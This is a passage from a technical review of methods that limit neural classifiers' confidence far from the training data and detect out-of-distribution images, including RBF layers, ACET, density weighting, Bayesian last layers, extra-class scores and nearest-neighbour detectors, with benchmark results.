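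In the two-point example, q after the first layer is h(x). The table shows the larger class probability with and without the mechanism. The network in the last column has an additional first-layer unit at −1, and its output units for classes A and B are centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| x | One first-layer unit, no depression | One first-layer unit, with depression | Two first-layer units, with depression |
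|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (class A) | 99.9% | 1.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 (class B) | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the mechanism, the network can no longer recognise class A without a centre near it. Without one, the loss on that class would be high, so minimising the loss now favours putting a centre there.

Training got round this mechanism by making units very wide, as described earlier, until Khanna and colleagues scaled each unit's output by the ratio of its current γ to its initial value. If γ falls to a hundredth of its initial value, the unit's output is at most 0.01, which is too low to keep q near 1. They had first tried multiplying by γ itself, because a normal distribution also becomes lower as it becomes wider, but that made training unstable.

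Low confidence far from the data then follows from the formulas. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest first-layer centre, and γ the smallest γ in that layer. Let M be the product of the largest width ratios in the three hidden layers of a four-layer network. Each later layer can increase q by a factor of at most 1.05 times its largest ratio, so no class probability can exceed

1.05³ M exp(−γr²)

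This tends to zero as r grows, whatever the other weights are. As with a single Gaussian layer, a small γ can still make the required distance too large to be useful.

The repeated multiplication also makes deep networks hard to train. If the strongest unit in every layer outputs 0.5, q is 0.14 after three layers and 0.0015 after ten, and the gradients shrink too. Khanna and colleagues therefore used only four or five layers. They regard vanishing gradients and the lack of convolutions as the two main problems still to solve.

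### Results on raw digits

On MNIST, a four-layer network working directly on pixels correctly classified over 99.5% of the training digits and over 97.5% of the test digits, so most of its test errors were failures to generalise. De Alfaro's ReLU network, which also had no convolutions, reached a test accuracy of 98.62%.

The multi-layer RBF network had an AUROC of 0.95 against both Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with false-positive rates of 32% and 35% at 95% recall. Barbu and Mou's standard convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.989 against Fashion-MNIST. The RBF network was worse at detecting clothing even though, unlike the convolutional network, it is certain to lose confidence far from the data in pixel space. Khanna and colleagues think it could not learn good enough features without convolutions.

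### Results on frozen features

For harder datasets, Khanna and colleagues used the network as a classification head that received features from a large frozen network instead of pixels. The table shows their results with DINOv2 features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet. The last three columns are different OOD scores for the same images and do not change the ordinary head's labels.

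| Training set | Accuracy, RBF head | Accuracy, ordinary head | Near-OOD AUROC, RBF head | Softmax confidence | k-NN distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.79% | 98.13% | 0.960 | 0.867 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.25% | 87.62% | 0.892 | 0.839 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-200 | 94.61% | 94.95% | 0.902 | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.62% | 77.94% | 0.788 | 0.678 | 0.775 | 0.838 |

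The RBF head is 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary head on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, but 0.7 points more accurate on the full ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet gain may be due more to a weak ordinary head than to a strong RBF head, since Geirhos and colleagues' linear probe reached 86.3% on features from a larger DINOv2 model.

With features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the RBF head lost 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on ImageNet-1K.

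The RBF head detected OOD images better than softmax confidence on every dataset, with both kinds of features. Khanna and colleagues conclude that RBF layers are inherently better at OOD detection than linear layers. But softmax confidence looks like an unusually weak baseline here. In all four near-OOD tests with DINOv2, its false-positive rate at 95% recall was exactly 100%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.867 unless many scores are tied. If more than 5% of the OOD images have confidences that round to exactly 1, no threshold can catch 95% of the OOD images without also flagging every ordinary image.

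GEN, a generalised entropy of the ordinary head's softmax probabilities, supports this explanation because it needs no new units. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.970 on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than the RBF head's, and 0.884 on CIFAR-100, slightly lower. Most of the apparent advantage of RBF layers on these two datasets therefore disappears when the ordinary head is scored with GEN. On ImageNet-1K, however, GEN reached only 0.702, and the RBF head kept a clear advantage.

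Khanna and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the head from one to four, using CLIP features and CIFAR-10. As they added layers, softmax confidence from the ReLU heads became worse at detecting OOD images, while the RBF heads improved slightly. They suggest that the extra ReLU layers cause feature collapse within the head, even when the frozen features keep the images apart.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of the features. On features from a frozen ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet, the RBF head reached only 69.6% on CIFAR-100. Published networks of the same type reach about 77%, although they were trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

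### A better detector that leaves the classifier alone

The relative Mahalanobis distance detected OOD images better than the RBF head in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered near-OOD and far-OOD tests on four datasets with two kinds of features. The exceptions were the two tests on CIFAR-10 with CLIP features. For this score, one fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, using the same covariance for all classes, and another to the features of all classes together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean minus the squared distance to the overall mean, with each distance scaled by the covariance of its distribution.

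The score is separate from the classifier, so the ordinary head keeps its 98.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while the near-OOD AUROC rises from 0.867 to 0.983. The DINOv2 features already contained the information needed to recognise most OOD images. On these benchmarks, replacing the head with Gaussian layers was unnecessary and was not the best way to use that information. Khanna and colleagues point out that such scores can also be combined with an RBF head.

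However, the relative Mahalanobis distance does not guarantee detection far from the data, even in feature space. Suppose there are two equally common classes with means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall variance is then 2 in the first direction and 1 in the second. For a feature vector (x₁, x₂), the score is

(|x₁| − 1)² + x₂² − (x₁²/2 + x₂²) = (|x₁| − 1)² − x₁²/2

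x₂ cancels, so (1, 1000) gets the same score as (1, 0), which is the mean of a class. An RBF layer on the same two features would have almost no confidence at (1, 1000), and the k-NN distance there would be enormous. The best detector in these benchmarks is thus blind to some extremely distant features, which the benchmark images evidently seldom have.

### RBF layers in research from 2026

Researchers have continued to put RBF layers into larger networks. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) places RBF modules with a database that grows during training in the blocks of a residual network, and tests them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses RBF networks as temporary heads while another network learns from unlabelled images. The aim is interpretability, in particular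 judging the quality of the learned features from the RBF head's parameters.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) is closer to the work of Khanna and colleagues. It concerns classifiers that learn new classes over time and describes layers that apply radial basis functions to each input value separately, then add up the results. The output of such a layer can stay large however far one input value moves from the training data. For the input (1, 1000), the functions of the second value are close to zero, but those of the first give the same output as for a training example whose first value is 1. The output of a Gaussian unit that measures distance over both values would be close to zero.

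## ReLU classifiers with a guarantee of low confidence far away

Gaussian units give low confidence far from the data but are hard to train. Another option is to keep the ReLU network and its accuracy, and correct its confidence. Extra training can lower confidence on many unfamiliar inputs, but guaranteeing low confidence far from the data requires changing the formula that produces the class probabilities.

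### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues train a network to be uncertain about noise. Half of each training batch consists of labelled images and the other half of noise images. Some noise images have random pixel values and others are training images with shuffled pixels, and all of them are blurred and then stretched to full contrast. For each noise image z, a search of 40 steps looks for the most confidently classified image u that differs from z by at most 0.3 in any pixel value. The loss is

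mean of −log p_y(x) over labelled images + λ × mean of max_u log(max_c p_c(u)) over noise images

where y is the correct class of x, and λ = 1. The second term is smallest when all classes have equal probability at u. The method is called adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). The search matters, because a version without it left the CIFAR-10 network with 98.5% confidence on deliberately altered noise, compared with 11.2% for ACET.

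| Training set | Test error, normal training | Test error, ACET | Mean confidence on altered noise, ACET | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.66% | 16.2% | 3 × 10^15 |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.52% | 10.1% | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.44% | 11.2% | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.24% | 1.3% | 9.9 |

ACET hardly changes the test error. It also helps with some kinds of real images that were not used in training. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981. Against CIFAR-100, however, the confidence stayed at 76% and the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.852, apparently because the noise used in training has little in common with photographs of unfamiliar animals.

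The last column shows why ACET gives no guarantee. ACET changes the weights, but the network is still piecewise linear, so its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. ACET made high confidence harder to reach on three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the median factor was 9.9 with or without it. The noise images all have pixel values between 0 and 1, so the loss directly controls confidence only within that range. When Hein and colleagues returned the enlarged CIFAR-100 noise images to the valid range, none had more than 95% confidence after ACET, compared with 99.8% after normal training.

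### Weighting the classifier by two densities

Bayes' rule only compares the known classes with each other. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, add the missing alternative, that the input came from somewhere else. They model the density of training images, q_in(x), and the density of other images, q_out(x). If s_c(x) is the softmax probability from an ordinary ReLU network with C classes, the corrected probability is

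p_c(x) = [q_in(x) s_c(x) + λ q_out(x)/C] / [q_in(x) + λ q_out(x)]

Here λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs, which they set to 1. The formula is a weighted average of the network's answer and equal class probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes and the network is practically certain of one. If the densities q_in and q_out are equal, the corrected confidence is 55%. If q_out is 100 times as large as q_in, the corrected confidence is 10.9%.

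Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Training keeps every Gaussian in q_out at least twice as wide as the widest one in q_in. Far from the data, q_in therefore shrinks much faster than q_out, and the corrected probabilities all tend to 1/C. The network's own confidence does not affect this limit, because s_c(x) cannot exceed 1. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures over more powerful models of images because nobody knew how to control their densities far from the data.

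The guarantee meets the strict definition of low far-field confidence, with one radius that works in every direction. It depends on distances between inputs rather than between features, so it holds even when features collapse. For example, a network that ignores the second value gives the input (1, 1000) features like those of a training example, but q_in is still very low for that input.

The correction adds the same amount to every class, so it cannot change which class has the highest probability. The network's labels can still change, because Meinke and Hein train the network and the densities together. They also train the network to give equal class probabilities on pictures from a large collection of small web images.

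### Treating the weights as uncertain

Normal training settles on a single value for each weight, even though the data leave the weights partly undetermined. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the weight vector of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. For a network with two classes and features φ(x), the average probability of one class over this distribution is approximately

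p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x))), where z(x) = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

Multiplying the features by α multiplies the numerator by α, and for large α the denominator grows at the same rate, so the ratio z levels off. Its absolute value never exceeds ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for a Gaussian over the weights of all the layers.

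An upper bound on confidence can be below 100% and still be very high. Suppose the network has one feature, φ, whose weight has a mean of 4.

| Variance of the weight | Confidence at φ = 1 | Limit as φ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| 100 | 65.3% | 65.4% |

Confidence rises with φ in every row, but by less than it would without the variance. The same is true along any ray from the origin if the network has no offsets, because its features then grow in proportion to the input, so an enlarged training image gets at least as much confidence as the original. Noise can still get low confidence if its features point in a direction where the weights are very uncertain. The ceiling for the last-layer method applies to ordinary images as well as distant ones, so lowering it towards 50% would make the classifier unsure of everything.

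Kristiadi and colleagues use a Laplace approximation to fit the Gaussian to a network that is already trained. The Gaussian's mean is the trained weight vector, and its variance is large in directions where the weights can change without increasing the loss much. With two classes, z has the same sign as the original score, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. One remaining parameter, the prior variance of the weights, controls how much the method lowers confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues choose a value that gives both a good fit to validation images and low confidence on noise.

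On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise multiplied by 100, and raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. It also reduced mean confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The proof covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. For noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, confidence was still 99.9% and the AUROC was only 0.096. A Gaussian over all the layers lowered confidence on MNIST to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973, but it took 21.5 seconds to classify the test set, compared with 0.9 seconds for the last-layer method.

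### An extra class whose score grows faster

The Bayesian method does not bring confidence down to 50% because the score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. In 2021, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig published an extension with infinitely many features to deal with this remaining overconfidence. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues object that the extension fixes the problem only for distant inputs and treats detecting nearby ones as "more of an afterthought".

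Their own method adds a class for OOD inputs. The known classes keep their usual scores, w_c·φ(x) + b_c, and the extra class gets

f_extra(x) = Σ_i v_i φ_i(x)² + b_extra

where every weight v_i is positive. If the features grow in proportion to α, the known classes' scores grow at most in proportion to α and the extra score in proportion to α². The extra class eventually wins, and the probability of every known class tends to zero. Giving a ReLU network an ordinary extra class does not have this effect, because its score also grows linearly and another class may grow faster.

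The two-point example shows how the weights determine where this happens. The linear classifier had scores −2x for class A and 2x for class B. With an extra score of x² − 6, the confidence in class B is 98.1% at the training point x = 1 and 95.3% at x = 3. The extra class overtakes class B at about x = 3.6 and has 88% of the probability at x = 4. With an extra score of 0.01x² − 6, the confidence at x = 1 is almost the same, but the extra class doesn't overtake class B until about x = 203.

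Rashid and colleagues also prove that no known class's probability can tend to 1, whatever kind of network computes the features. In the example, class B's lead over the extra class is 2x − x² + 6, which is at most 7, so confidence in class B never exceeds 99.91%. With the smaller weight, the lead can reach 106, so the upper limit on confidence is too close to 100% to be useful.

The stronger result, that the extra class wins, applies to almost every ray along which the features keep growing. It does not give a single radius beyond which the extra class wins for every input. As in the earlier example of feature collapse, the input (1, 1000) still gets 98.1% confidence if the network's only feature is φ = x₁.

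### Accuracy before and after the correction

The table compares each method with the ordinary network from the same experiments. The baselines differ between rows because the researchers used different networks and training procedures.

| Method | Proven limit on confidence far away | CIFAR-10 test error, before and after | CIFAR-100 test error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | None | 8.87% → 8.44% | 31.97% → 32.24% |
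| Density weighting | Tends to 1/C in every direction | 5.6% → 5.8% | 23.3% → 25.9% |
| Gaussian over the last layer | Stays below a fixed ceiling, for two classes | Same labels with two classes | Same labels with two classes |
| Extra class, trained from the start | Tends to 0 for known classes along almost every suitable ray | 5.1% → 6.5% | 22.7% → 28.1% |
| Extra class, added by fine-tuning | Tends to 0 for known classes along almost every suitable ray | 5.1% → 5.5% | 22.7% → 23.2% |

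Meinke and Hein's method raises the test error by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on four of their five datasets, but by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100. They state that it causes no loss of test accuracy. The extra class also raises the error most on CIFAR-100, by 5.4 points, if it is present from the start of training. Adding it to a trained network and training for a few more epochs reduces the increase to half a point.

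The extra class may explain only part of the loss in accuracy. In the same experiments, an ordinary extra class with a linear score had an error of 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on CIFAR-100. Training the network without an extra class, to assign every class equal probability on the same additional images, resulted in errors of 4.5% and 22.9%. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning an extra class alongside a hundred others, and the squared score made it worse only on CIFAR-100.

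These losses are much smaller than the 12 and 24 points that Barbu and Mou's plain Gaussian layer lost. A model can guarantee low confidence far from the data without losing much accuracy, provided that the ReLU network still does the classifying.

### How far away the guarantees take effect

Rashid and colleagues tested their guarantee far outside the range of valid images. They multiplied noise images by 10,000 or moved them a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Two valid CIFAR images are at most 55 apart, so even the smaller displacement is about 180 times that distance. The extra class detected all of these inputs on all five datasets, which confirms the proof but does not show how well the class detects out-of-distribution photographs.

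For density weighting, a simplified case gives a more relevant distance. Suppose that there are two classes and 784 input values, and that the ReLU network is practically certain of every label. The training images follow a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each direction, and other images follow one with the same centre and twice the width. At a distance r from the centre, the ratio of the densities is

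q_in(x) / q_out(x) = 2^784 exp(−3r²/8)

With λ = 1, the corrected confidence falls from 99% at r = 37.9 to 51% at r = 38.2. The drop is abrupt because small differences in density add up over 784 dimensions.

A typical training image in this example is 28 from the centre, and two training images are usually about 40 apart. An input that lies 38.2 from the centre in a typical direction is about 47 from most training images. It would lose nearly all its confidence despite being only a fifth farther from the training images than they are from one another. (The general formula for this distance that Meinke and Hein print appears to omit a factor of √2 from its main term, which gives 27 here instead of 38. The mistake does not affect the limit.)

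Meinke and Hein first rescale real images so that directions in which the training images vary little count for more, and the distance then depends on where training puts the 200 Gaussians. On CIFAR-10, 529 of the 10,000 ordinary test images had a confidence below 11%, where the minimum is 10%. The share was 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and 0.08% on SVHN, and no MNIST image had such a low confidence. Some ordinary photographs of cats and ships therefore get almost as low a confidence as noise.

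### Certifying low confidence around a single input

A limit at infinity is not the only thing that density weighting makes it possible to prove. Meinke and Hein also calculate an upper bound on confidence for every image within a distance R of a chosen image x₀. They assume the worst case for both densities, with every Gaussian centre in q_in a distance R closer than it is to x₀, and every centre in q_out a distance R farther away. If b is the ratio of q_in to q_out under this assumption, then everywhere in the ball

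p_c(x) ≤ (1/C) (1 + Cb/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

For ten classes and λ = 1, a confidence of at most 11% requires b ≤ 1/89. A computer can then find the largest R that satisfies this condition.

The bound is conservative because no single image can be closer to all the training centres and farther from all the other centres by the full distance R. In the simplified example, a typical image from the wider Gaussian is 56 from the centre. The formula certifies a confidence of at most 51% within about 9.5 of that image. The true distance is nearly 18, because confidence stays below 51% until r, the distance from the centre, falls to 38.2.

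Meinke and Hein certified balls around 200 noise images for each of five datasets, within which confidence is at most 1.1/C. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other classifiers, using 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. A search succeeded if it found an image on which the classifier was more confident than on the median test image.

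| Training set | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | ACET | Density weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% |

Outlier exposure trains a network to give equal class probabilities to a large collection of other images, without searching for the worst case or changing the formula. The trained network detected ordinary noise images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988 on CIFAR-10, yet the search succeeded in every ball. Good results on noise images are therefore very weak evidence that a detector will work on the images around them.

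ACET did nearly as well as density weighting, although it has no proven guarantee. This version of ACET was trained on the same web images as the other methods instead of noise. When Meinke and Hein trained it on uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, the search succeeded in 64.5% of the balls on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the shape of the balls, which overlap little with the region that ACET searches during training. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, whereas a certificate covers a precisely defined set of images.

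The balls in these experiments all surround random noise. The formula works for any starting image, including a photograph, but it gives a useful radius only if q_out is much larger than q_in at that image. A picture of an unfamiliar animal may not meet that condition if it is statistically similar to CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Whether the guarantee helps with real images

The methods with a guarantee also detect many real OOD images, but most of the improvement seems to come from the extra images they train on. Rashid and colleagues compared classifiers with and without guarantees on CIFAR-10. The table shows FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal, so lower is better. The third column is an average over six OOD test sets, two of which are noise.

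| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Six OOD test sets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Extra class with a linear score | 20% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Extra class with a squared score | 0% | 6.0% | 27.3% |
| Gaussian mixture on the ordinary network's features | 0% | 38.0% | 71.0% |

The two versions of the extra class perform almost equally on the ordinary test sets, but only the version with the squared score guarantees low confidence far from the training data. The Gaussian mixture, which was not trained on OOD images, detects all the distant noise but misses more CIFAR-100 images than the ordinary network's softmax confidence does.

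Meinke and Hein's results fit this pattern. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, density weighting had an AUROC of 0.982 against SVHN and 0.942 against CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, which used the same additional images but has no guarantee, had 0.988 and 0.953. The ordinary network had 0.958 and 0.873.

None of the methods helps much when there are many classes and the OOD images resemble the training images. When Rashid and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 79.2% of the OOD images as normal, compared with 80.5% for a network with a squared extra class and 88.9% when that class was added by fine-tuning. In Meinke and Hein's experiments on the same pair of datasets, density weighting raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.802, while outlier exposure reached 0.816.

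Real OOD photographs mostly lie outside the regions where these guarantees apply. The guarantees matter more for unbounded measurements and for inputs that someone has deliberately searched for. For unbounded measurements, density weighting protects most completely, because it covers every direction and does not depend on what information the network's features preserve.

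## Nearest-neighbour detectors added to a trained ReLU classifier

A program can also add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs without changing the classifier or its confidence. The ReLU network chooses the label, and the program withholds it if the k-NN distance between the input's features and those of the training examples is too large. The network needs no retraining, so its labels stay the same.

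The drawback is that some ordinary inputs get no label. Suppose that a network labels 94.2% of ordinary images correctly and the test rejects 5% of them. The network's accuracy on the accepted images is then between 93.9%, if it labelled all the rejected ones correctly, and 99.2%, if it mislabelled them all. Accuracy therefore hardly falls even in the worst case, but one ordinary image in twenty goes to a person or gets no answer.

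### Deep k-NN detection step by step

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this arrangement on standard image benchmarks. Their method works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and take its feature vector φ(x), which the network computes just before the output layer.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and store the result.
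3. Compute z in the same way for a new image, and find the distance to its k-th nearest stored vector.
4. Reject the image if this distance exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 95% of in-distribution images pass.

Setting the threshold requires no OOD images. After the vectors are scaled to unit length, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This distance is 0.52 at 30°, 1 at 60° and 1.41 at 90°. ReLU features are never negative, so the angle between two feature vectors cannot exceed 90° and the distance cannot exceed √2.

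Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000, and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes the test accept everything near it, whereas with k = 50 an input needs 50 training images nearby. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so with k = 1,000 an input must be close to most of a class or to parts of several classes. The average distance to the k nearest images worked about as well as the distance to the k-th.

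The table compares the k-NN distance with three other scores. The energy score is log Σ exp(f_c), which is high when any class score f_c is high. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the covariance of the features. The results are averages over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC |
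|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 0.909 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Energy | 38.0% | 0.931 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 0.865 | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| k-NN distance | 29.2% | 0.946 | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| k-NN distance, contrastive training | 11.1% | 0.979 | 38.5% | 0.909 |

On ImageNet, the k-NN distance has the lowest average FPR95 of the four scores on the ordinary network only because of the texture test set. It wrongly accepts 10.9% of texture images as in-distribution, compared with 53.7% for the energy score. On the other three sets, which show plants, animals and scenes, it accepts 68.9% on average, more than energy (60.0%) or softmax confidence (66.6%).

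The last row of the table requires a different network, trained with supervised contrastive learning to place the features of images from the same class close together. This training also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 95.1%. Much of the method's reputation comes from results on these networks. For example, the headline improvement of 24.8 percentage points in FPR95 on ImageNet is relative to a Mahalanobis detector on the same contrastively trained network.

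### Memory and search time

A ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so the features of the whole ImageNet training set come to about 2.6 billion numbers, or roughly 10 gigabytes at 32 bits each. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) halves the memory by storing each number in 16 bits, and mentions subsampling as a way to speed up the nearest-neighbour search.

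Sun and colleagues found that a small sample of features is enough. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 changed only from 54.7% to 54.3%. The link between distance and density explains why. A density estimate from ten neighbours has a random error of about 1/√10, or 32%, but the distance varies as the density to the power −1/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. If d is 20, a 32% error in the density changes the distance by less than 2%.

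With the full set, classification and search together took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for classification alone. With the 1% sample, the search added no measurable time. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 40 methods, lists k-NN among those that can make inference slower by orders of magnitude. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast neighbour search, so the difference may be due more to software than to the method.

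Storing features also creates a privacy risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to extract information about the training images from the stored features, which matters if the images are, for example, medical scans.

### Scaling to unit length removes the growth with distance

The k-NN distance from an input to the training data grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The distance between unscaled ReLU features also grows along most rays, but scaling the features to unit length removes this growth.

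As with the Gaussian output layers, the features far out on a ray are φ(αx) = αVx + c, where V and c are fixed. If Vx is not zero, dividing by the length gives

z(αx) = (Vx + c/α) / ‖Vx + c/α‖ → u, where u = Vx / ‖Vx‖

The direction of the features therefore converges to u as α grows. The distance to stored vector z_i tends to √(2 − 2u·z_i), and the k-NN distance tends to the k-th smallest of these values. This limit is small if at least k stored vectors point in nearly the same direction as u.

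For example, suppose a network computes the two features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂ + 1). A training input at (3, 0) has the features (3, 1). The table shows the distance to this training example as a test input moves outwards.

| Input | Distance between raw features | Distance after scaling to unit length |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 3 | 0.16 |
| (30, 0) | 27 | 0.29 |
| (3000, 0) | 2,997 | 0.32 |

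If the threshold is 0.4, a 1-NN detector accepts all of these inputs. If the network has no offsets, c is zero and the scaled distance does not change along the ray. A cat photograph with every pixel value multiplied by a million then has the same k-NN distance as the original. The classifier assigns a probability of almost 1 to its label for the scaled photograph, and the detector accepts it.

A second test that rejects unusually long feature vectors would fix most of this. Whenever Vx is not zero, the length of φ(αx) grows without limit as α increases, so the test would catch distant inputs on those rays. It would still miss inputs affected by feature collapse.

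### Why Sun and colleagues scale the features anyway

On a contrastively trained ImageNet network, scaling feature vectors to unit length lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without scaling, the detector must therefore have accepted nearly all the OOD images as in-distribution.

Scaling feature vectors to length 1 helps a nearest-neighbour detector because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, as Pearce and colleagues also found. Suppose that two ordinary images have feature vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60°, so they are 10 apart. An OOD image has a feature vector of length 3 at an angle of 75° to one of them. Its distance from that image is 9.7, so it seems closer than the other ordinary image does. After scaling, the other ordinary image is at a distance of 1.00 and the OOD image is farther away, at 1.22.

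This is strong evidence that raw distances work badly on real photographs, at least in that network. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary networks, because contrastive training usually compares only the directions of vectors and so does little to control their lengths. Sun and colleagues report that a plain neighbour distance also performs poorly on a standard classifier's features, but the 61-point figure comes from a contrastively trained network.

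Scaling also discards the length of the feature vector, which is a useful clue if OOD images have short feature vectors. Softmax confidence and the energy score both use this length. Some published descriptions of the method omit the scaling step. For instance, the formula in *Catalyst* (2026) averages the distances between unscaled features. Results labelled "k-NN" in different papers may therefore come from quite different detectors.

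### Using neighbours to check the label

Earlier methods used neighbours to judge whether the network's label was right. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Papernot and McDaniel, compares an input's representation with those of the training data at every layer, to check whether the training data support the label. It then calibrates its confidence with conformal prediction, which compares the input's score with the scores of held-out examples.

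Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a simpler check called the trust score:

trust(x) = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class)

When the classifier agrees with the nearest neighbour, the trust score is the inverse of the distance ratio that Mendes Júnior and colleagues used, so it also tends to 1 far from the data. A score below 1 means that the nearest example is not from the predicted class. In the earlier two-point example, a classifier that wrongly predicts "B" at x = −0.5 gets a score of 0.33.

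Jiang and colleagues found that trust scores identified both correctly classified examples (high scores) and misclassified ones (low scores) more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about the data, the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most likely class, on examples with high trust scores. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) relies on this guarantee to estimate how far down the classifier ranks the true class.

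The guarantee covers only the choice between known classes. A Bayes-optimal classifier for cats and dogs also labels every bird as one or the other, so agreement with it does not show that the input is a cat or a dog. A bird whose features are near those of cats and far from those of dogs gets a high trust score.

### Multiplying confidence by similarity

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine classifier confidence with nearest-neighbour distance because they expect the two scores to fail on different inputs. If the training classes are cats and dogs, an image of a fox may fall in the narrow gap between them, where the classifier has low confidence but the nearest training image is not far away. Far outside both classes, the classifier is overconfident but the distance is large.

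Their score multiplies the input's confidence s(x) by a guidance term:

score(x) = s(x) × (1/k) Σ s_i cos(z_i, z)

Here s_i is the classifier's confidence in stored image i, and the sum covers the k stored images with the largest values of s_i cos(z_i, z). By default, s is the energy score. Suppose s(x) = 10. If the neighbours have s_i = 20 and a cosine of 0.9, the score is 180. If their cosine is only 0.3, the score falls to 60. If the cosine is 0.9 but the neighbours lie near a class boundary, where s_i is only 8, the score is 72.

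The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet, averaged over five OOD test sets. Park and colleagues stored 1% of the training features and used k = 10.

| Network | Energy | k-NN distance | Neighbour guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| MobileNet | 88.7% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 38.4% | 54.5% | 34.2% |
| RegNet | 24.7% | 31.3% | 16.5% |

The combination beat both of its parts on all four networks. The gain was small on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 64.6% compared with 66.3% for energy alone. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to a weak network, since the method needs both good confidence scores and good features.

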